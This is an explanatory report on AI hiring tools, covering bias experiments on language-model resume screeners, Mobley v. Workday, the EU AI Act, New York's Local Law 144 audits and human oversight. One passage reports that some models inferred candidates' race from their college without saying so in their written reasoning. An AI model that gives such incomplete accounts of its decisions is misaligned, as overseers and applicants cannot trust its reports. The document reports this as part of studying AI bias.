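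A developer could make the false positive rates equal, but then precision or the miss rate would have to differ between the groups. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but the conflict remains unless the tool becomes perfect or the base rates become equal, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most. Disparate-impact law starts with pass rates and then lets the employer justify a gap. The employer here would therefore argue that its tool predicts good performance equally well for both groups.

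That defence depends on how the employer decided who was "qualified". If it used managers' past ratings, and those managers had underrated group B for years, then part of the difference in base rates results from discrimination. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, because the arithmetic is correct even when the ratings are biased.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers usually test a screener for bias by giving it similar CVs under different names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and had three language models rank the CVs by how closely they matched each job. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage over Black-associated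 names in 85% of the tests, and women's names had a significant advantage over men's in 11%. These figures measure how often a bias appeared, not how large it was.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names, experience and education. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

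In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview each candidate. The models showed little bias when the prompt was short and told them not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Some models also inferred race from the college on a CV without mentioning this in their written reasoning.

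The experiments differ on which groups the models disadvantage, probably because they used different models and tasks. All the models are more than a year old, so current products may not have the same biases. The third experiment has the most practical lesson because it shows that a vendor can test a model with a simple prompt, find no bias, and sell it to an employer whose own instructions bring the bias back. An employer could not defend a biased tool by arguing that it disadvantages white men, since Title VII protects them too.

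Human recruiters are biased too. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. An and colleagues found effects of similar size, so replacing a recruiter with a language model might not change the average level of discrimination much. But a single screening product can apply the same bias at thousands of companies, whereas biased recruiters at different firms do not all reject the same people.

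### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case on AI hiring concerns who is responsible when software has a disparate impact. Workday sells recruitment software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. According to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether its tools discriminate.

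The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC filed a brief supporting his claims. The judge then rejected the argument that Workday intended to discriminate and allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

The July 2024 ruling also addressed Workday's objection that its customers do the hiring. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains the court's distinction. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove all applicants over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools, however, allegedly do part of a recruiter's job by rejecting some candidates and recommending others, so the applicants could sue Workday as an agent of the employers.

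The developer is responsible for what its AI contributes, and the employer for criteria it chose itself. This division is sensible but can be hard to apply, because in a modern screener the employer's instructions and the model's behaviour combine to produce one score. Karvonen and Marks's experiment shows that bias can come from the combination. The court has left until later in the case whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any disparity.

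In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The court replied in its order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the standard of proof at this stage is low and that the court looks more closely after both sides have gathered evidence.

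More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring wider class claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November by asking the court to refuse the new classes and break up the existing group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. These points weaken the individual stories but do little to settle whether there was disparate impact, because most job applications fail anyway. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's platform handled 356 million applications in 2024 and employers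 made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Only comparing different groups' pass rates could show whether the software made the odds worse for some of them.

### Knowing and proving

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data for such a comparison. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled them. In July it confirmed that Workday did not possess the records either, even though they are on its servers, because they are in password-protected accounts that its contracts bar it from freely accessing. Strydom reports that the May ruling also let Workday keep its own bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had used the results to give legal advice. The data the plaintiffs did obtain does not include applicants' ages, and Workday says their expert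 therefore could not analyse the age claim.

Relying on victims to enforce the law is a serious problem because most rejected applicants never learn that software screened them, and one person's rejection proves almost nothing. iTutorGroup was an unusually easy case because its rule was absolute, so one applicant could expose it with two applications. If a screener lowered women's chances by two percentage points, no individual woman could detect it.

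Supporters of this strategy answer that plaintiffs can demand records from the employers, although that is slow when there are hundreds of them. A public agency can also investigate without waiting for a victim to work out what happened, and courts can adjust who has to prove what. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer with a wholly opaque pay system had to prove it was not discriminating once women showed that they earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it ruled that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can count as part of the evidence against it. Applied to AI, these rulings would give employers a reason to keep good records, since an employer that cannot explain its screener may lose its case.

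Lawmakers can also write a discrimination rule specifically for AI, as Illinois did with HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026. An employer violates the law if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, promotion, dismissal or other employment decisions. It also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected trait. Postcodes can reveal race because many American neighbourhoods are still racially divided. The employer must tell employees when it uses AI for these purposes, and people can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and later sue.

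Under the Illinois law, as under disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for the discriminatory effect of its AI regardless of motive. One disadvantage compared with older discrimination law is that the Illinois law has to define AI, so an employer can dispute whether its software qualifies. The law does not prescribe a method for employers to follow, whereas New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, imposed a duty of care. An Illinois employer that never tests its screening software does not break the law by that omission alone, but it takes a considerable risk.

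### Looking for bias in the data

The EU has added a precaution to its ordinary discrimination law. Article 10 of the AI Act, which will apply to hiring software from December 2027, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect, so a developer could not rely on American engineers' CVs to test a tool for hiring nurses in French hospitals.

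A developer cannot check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The 2026 amendment therefore adds a provision that allows developers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. According to ALFIE's article, this use must be strictly necessary, and the developer must disguise people's identities, limit access, delete the data afterwards and record its reasons. The permission matters most for traits such as ethnicity, disability and religion, because sex and age are not in the specially protected category and developers already had more freedom to test for them.

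Article 10 is a useful complement to lawsuits because it applies before harm occurs and does not depend on a victim noticing the harm. But like the Act's testing rules, it requires a process rather than a result. It does not set a maximum gap between groups or specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use.

Article 10 also has a gap for products built on somebody else's model. If a developer does not train a model, the article covers only the data it uses for testing. The small firm that makes the recruitment screener is probably in this position, so it must test with suitable data but has no duty to examine the frontier model's training data. Testing the finished screener is still worthwhile, arguably more than inspecting the training data, because the screener's scores are what affect applicants.

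### The federal retreat

American discrimination law is weaker in practice than it was when Mobley sued, although Congress has not changed it. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, ordering federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC, which had supported Mobley's disparate-impact claims, was closing its pending complaints of that kind.

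The administration went further on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The main target was the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. A proposal to withdraw decades-old EEOC guidelines on unintentional hiring bias has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC also voted in October to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records.

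The opinion would make disparate impact much harder to prove. In the Justice Department's summary, an employer would only need to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity, and identify a fairer, equally effective alternative. The opinion also holds that the law should reach only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted by Knappenberger).

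If courts adopted this reading, it would protect most AI screeners. A tool that compares CVs with job descriptions will almost always have some plausible connection to the job. Applicants could hardly design an equally effective alternative without access to the software and its results. A test for likely intent would also miss the typical case, in which AI disadvantages people without anyone intending it.

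So far, courts do not have to adopt the opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge refused to throw out the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. State law has therefore become a more important protection, which leaves applicants in states with weaker laws worse off.

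The federal government is also giving up some of its evidence of discrimination. Since 1966 the EEOC had required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year. In July 2026 the agency proposed to stop (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports could encourage racial stereotyping and lead employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former commissioners replied that the agency would lose an important way to find discrimination. The commission finalized the decision in December by two votes to one (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not have shown that a screener was biased. But they helped the EEOC decide which companies to investigate, which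 matters when victims do not know they have a case.

### Do impact tests lead to quotas?

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument, which predates AI, is that an employer afraid of a disparate-impact lawsuit can protect itself by making its numbers look right, even if that means choosing people by race. The law would then cause the discrimination it is supposed to prevent.

New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because so few Black candidates had scored high enough, and it feared a lawsuit. The white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, but Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the "war" between them would come "sooner or later", in a passage quoted by the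 legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the opinion's reasoning in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. A disparity only begins the case, and an employer can keep a practice if it has a good reason for it. Title VII also states that employers do not have to give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. *Ricci* can support their position, because it shows that an employer that overreacts to a disparity can lose in court.

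The objection is strongest when the ratio alone decides the outcome. A company that believes any ratio under 0.8 means a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its results to reach 0.8 and little reason to ask whether its test is any good. The objection is weaker when courts take the employer's justification seriously. The practical answer is to make that justification easier to establish in advance, for example by publishing standards for showing that a screener predicts job performance. A company with a sound tool then need not worry about its ratio.

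With software, employers also have a better response than quotas. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so a vendor would be unwise to correct a biased screener by adding ten points to every woman's score. It can instead change what the screener measures. If the tool deducts points for employment gaps, which affects many mothers, the developer can remove that factor, rerun the same 400 CVs and check whether the difference between men and women shrinks and whether the new scores predict performance as well as the old ones. Nobody can rerun a human recruiter's decisions as neatly. The alternative that applicants must identify in court is therefore much easier to find for software, provided someone with access to it has a reason to look.

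Even a perfectly enforced discrimination law would not cover every unfair decision. An applicant whom a screener marks down for an unusual CV layout has no claim under it unless this practice disadvantages a protected group. If most large employers in an industry bought the same screener, that applicant might find it very hard to get a job there even though nobody had broken a discrimination law.

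## What does transparency achieve?

If software marks down a job applicant for the layout of her CV, she may have no claim in court but might still want to know what happened. An applicant who does have a claim needs to know before she can bring it. Transparency rules require companies to disclose this kind of information. The AI Act, SB 53, Illinois's employment law and the law that replaced Colorado's 2024 act all contain such rules.

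The word "transparency" covers at least five duties, which inform different people.

| Duty | Who learns something | How it should reduce harm | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that AI is in use | Applicants, customers, users | They can take care, ask for a person or go elsewhere | They have no real alternative |
| Label generated content | Anyone who sees it | They are harder to fool | The label disappears, or people mistake it for a verdict on truth |
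| Explain a decision | The person affected | They can correct a mistake or appeal | The explanation is vague, or nobody will reconsider |
| Document a system | The deployer | It can use the system properly and notice faults | It ignores the documents, or they don't fit its own set-up |
| Publish information | Researchers, journalists, regulators | They can find problems and put pressure on the company | The company publishes only what suits it |

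The effect of transparency depends largely on what people can do with the information. If a job advertisement mentions that software will score every CV, most applicants will apply anyway because they need a job. But if the employer tells an applicant that the software found no nursing licence on her CV, she can send a copy, though this helps only if someone then looks at it.

### What the EU requires

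Article 50 of the AI Act covers notices and labels, whether or not a system is high-risk. Most of it took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, developers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Developers of generative AI must also mark its output in a machine-readable form so that other software can detect that it is AI-generated.

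According to the European Commission's summary, deployers have separate duties. They must tell people when they use AI to read their emotions or sort them by physical traits. They must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

The 2026 amendment did not change most of these dates. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, the one exception is for generative systems that were already on the market before 2 August. Their developers had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, so this duty has covered older systems for only a few days. No one has to mark content from before August retroactively. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

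The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June, asks developers to mark AI-generated content in more than one way. A screenshot removes an image's metadata, while a watermark hidden in the pixels can survive a screenshot but not always heavy editing. Signing the code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The larger problem is that people who want to deceive others have a strong incentive to remove the marks or use a tool that doesn't add them.

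Article 50 does little for people whose CVs go through the recruitment screener, because they never interact with it directly. Applicants interviewed by a chatbot must already be told that it is a chatbot, but those ranked by software must wait until December 2027 for similar notice. Article 26 will then require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

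It is still unclear how detailed that explanation must be. European data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. The Court held that a company must describe, in a way the person can understand, how it actually used her data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough.

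Article 13, which also applies to hiring software from December 2027, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must include the system's performance for particular groups of people.

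An employer can do more with this information than an applicant can, since it can change the settings, demand a correction or buy another product. But it has less reason to care, because the mistakes mostly harm people it has rejected. The developer's instructions may also describe a different system from the one the employer ends up running. Karvonen and Marks found that the instructions an employer gives the system can bring out new biases, so a developer's figures could be accurate and still give the employer little information about its own version.

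### Do labels and explanations change minds?

AI labels affect what people believe, though not always usefully. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a representative sample of British adults. Half read a text labeled as AI-generated, and the other half read the same text without the label. The label made people think the text was less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results, possibly because most relied on volunteers.

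Lower trust is an improvement only when the content is wrong. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment that tested true and false claims separately. Labelling generated images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated, but it also made people more sceptical of true claims with generated images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. People apparently took a missing label as a sign of reliability. Article 50 could have the same side effect, because misleading photos taken with an ordinary camera need no label.

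The content of the label also matters. Another experiment in the same review found that labels about AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on people's intention to engage with them. Labels that warned of harm, alone or combined with the AI label, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Article 50 requires disclosure of origin, so it is better suited to telling people that content came from AI than to stopping misinformation from spreading.

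Companies can also reduce the effect by explaining why they used AI. Li and Lu showed people AI-generated news images accompanied by different reasons for using AI. People responded more favourably when the reason was to protect somebody's privacy than when it was to save money or when the image had only a disclaimer. They still trusted the news organisation less than if it had used photographs.

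Explaining how a model reached its answer does not necessarily help people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model weighted each feature of a flat, while others saw only its prediction. Seeing the workings did not make people any better at following the model when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, perhaps because they had too much to take in. This is a concern for Article 13, because the participants were in the position of a recruiter using a tool. It is less relevant to rejected applicants, who want an explanation so that they can challenge the result.

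### New York's experiment

The best test of transparency as a strategy is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

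The audit required by Local Law 144 reports impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool passes women at half the rate of men and still comply, although it might well be breaking discrimination law. The idea was that applicants would avoid biased employers, and that employers would adopt fairer tools to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits.

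New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets the city's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that rejects everyone outside the screener's top 30 would seem to meet this test, but one using the same software would not if its recruiter weighs the score equally with experience and education. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets the test, and applicants have no way to check.

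*Null Compliance* (2024) measured the result a few months after the law took effect. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The study explains why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers without an audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions,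 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or fast-food chains. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent to applicants later. But neither limitation explains why job seekers have so much trouble finding audits that the law requires employers to post in a clear and conspicuous place.

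Suspiciously few of the impact ratios in the published audits, nine of 386, were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had a reason to, because publishing a bad ratio provides evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, whereas hiding it leads to a fine only if the city notices, and the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

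### What the audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results in a larger collection. In *Auditing the Audits*, they analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

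Even a good ratio may mean little, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference it could make. If x applicants are missing from the figures, a group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

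Suppose a tool passes 45 of 100 women and half of the men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's pass rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 0.375, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women it passed, the ratio would rise to about 1.08. Across the audits that disclosed enough data, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, and the figure drops to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the others in race and sex.

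The law's method for measuring tools that give scores is also flawed. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the published ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer reads only the top 30 CVs, 25 might be from men and five from women.

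Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there is not enough historical data, and Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that had generated scores with a random number function. Random scores are unlikely to show discrimination against any group. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own decisions.

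### Who was checking?

The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, and called it "ineffective". The audit ran from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints from the public. When the auditors tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

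The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the quality of the data. The companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so they were among the more cooperative ones. Neither review covers companies that had published nothing.

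The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because the law's design would keep such evidence hidden even if non-compliance were widespread. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

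City politics have changed since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division at the agency. The agency's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. A determined agency could fix many of the problems the Comptroller found, but it would still have to investigate employers one at a time to learn which ones the law covers.

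### How open are the companies that build the models?

New York's law does not cover the companies that make the tools or the models behind them. Since 2023 a team led by Stanford University has produced the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores model companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, how the model works and how people use it. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.)

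The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covered ten companies, and the best scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose by 21 points to 58 in the 2024 edition. It fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The team changed some of the questions and the list of companies, so the editions are not strictly comparable, but the earlier improvement clearly didn't last.

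IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The large frontier companies scored in the middle, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that they want to avoid a very low ranking but have no incentive to be highly transparent.

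In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell to other businesses scored much better than the rest, earning about five times as many points on average on questions about how they build their models. One plausible reason is that a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the documents, while someone using a chatbot at home can only accept the terms offered.

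The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score highly by describing a dangerous model in great detail. It is most useful for showing what companies leave out when disclosure is voluntary. SB 53 and similar laws now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

### When is disclosure worth having?

One argument for transparency is its low cost. Adding a disclosure sentence to a job advertisement costs almost nothing, while making a high-risk system comply with the AI Act costs up to €40,400. Disclosure laws also don't require a legislature to decide how much bias is too much. Companies find it awkward to argue in public for secrecy, so these laws are easier to pass than bans. A legislature that knows little about a technology can use them to learn more before it writes stricter rules.

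Disclosure rules can also change what employers do even if no applicant reads the disclosures. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York because of the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to have an effect this way, by making employers measure their tools and consider whether they need them. Applicants may not benefit, though, because the human recruiters who replace the tools may be no fairer.

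Critics object that transparency leaves the work to the people with the least time and power. Someone who applied for 100 jobs and spent half an hour on each employer's website would need 50 hours, and would mostly find nothing. Any audit she did find would be a table of ratios with almost no explanation. It would have no figures for the employer's human recruiters, so she could not tell whether asking for a human recruiter would improve her chances. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

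The other objection is that disclosure rules can replace rules against the harm itself. A city council can announce that it has dealt with biased hiring software without banning any. Companies can benefit too. One vendor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection announced that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", which no Local Law 144 audit could establish. Disclosure doesn't have to replace other rules, because a legislature can pass both kinds. Illinois did, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) point out, so a notice there can lead to a complaint about the discrimination itself, whereas under New York's law an employer can violate only the duty to audit and disclose.

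The New York studies suggest several ways to write a better disclosure law. The most important is to stop companies from deciding whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system whose purpose is to score or rank applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Employers should also have to submit audits in a standard format to one public register that keeps old versions. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit at the same web address.

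Deciding what should follow from a bad result is harder. *Null Compliance* suggests a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. That would give bad results a consequence, but it would raise the same worry about quotas as the four-fifths rule. A milder option is to require any employer with a ratio under 0.8 to explain publicly why it still uses the tool. It would also help to give some protection to employers that publish bad results promptly and fix the problem, since employers that report honestly now take the greatest legal risk.

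The worst mistake in New York's law is that the duties on a hiring tool depend on how much weight a recruiter gives its score. The AI Act avoids this by basing the duties on the tool's intended purpose. Developers can still claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but they must then register the system, whereas a New York employer can exempt itself without telling anyone.

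## Does human oversight prevent harm?

Many laws are based on the idea that a person who can overrule an AI system will catch its mistakes. New York's lawmakers, for example, treated hiring software as less of a worry when a recruiter also weighs other factors. Most employers already use human review in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it.

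### Where the human stands

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a recruiter confirms every rejection. Engineers call this a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches the system act and steps in if something looks wrong. Someone can also review a decision afterwards, if the person it affects appeals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant role, "over the loop", in which a manager sets the system's objectives and checks its overall results.

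Human overseers of an AI hiring tool see different evidence depending on their role. A recruiter who approves rejections sees one case at a time, usually with the AI's answer already attached. Someone handling an appeal hears from an applicant who has a strong reason to point out a mistake, but only if that applicant knows about the decision and has the energy to contest it. If the tool passes women at half the rate of men, probably only a manager who checks the totals will notice.

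### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

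The word "solely" leaves unclear who made the decision when software produces a score and a person at another company acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores. It withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

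The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, the woman could not have obtained an explanation of the score, since SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

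Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could so count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another. In the recruitment example, the recruiter never reads the CVs of 370 rejected applicants. The score alone seems to settle those rejections, so Article 22 probably covers them already, long before the AI Act's hiring rules apply. It is less clear how often a recruiter would have to depart from the scores for them to stop counting as decisions.

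Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on such output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

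As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, Article 14 is particularly concerned with risks that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore inherits the problems that the engineers could not solve. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. (Some laws at least define meaningful human review, as Colorado's new one does.)

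### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Wilson and colleagues tested it on 528 people in the United States with a task much like the recruiter's. Participants read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. One candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the other four were about equally qualified men. Two of the four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, so anyone who chose three of the four had to favour one group. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations,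 supposedly from an AI, which the researchers had biased by a set amount. The table gives the estimates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% |
| Recommend only white candidates | 90% |
| Recommend only non-white candidates | 9% |

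When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied stereotypes, but none of the detailed comparisons was statistically significant.

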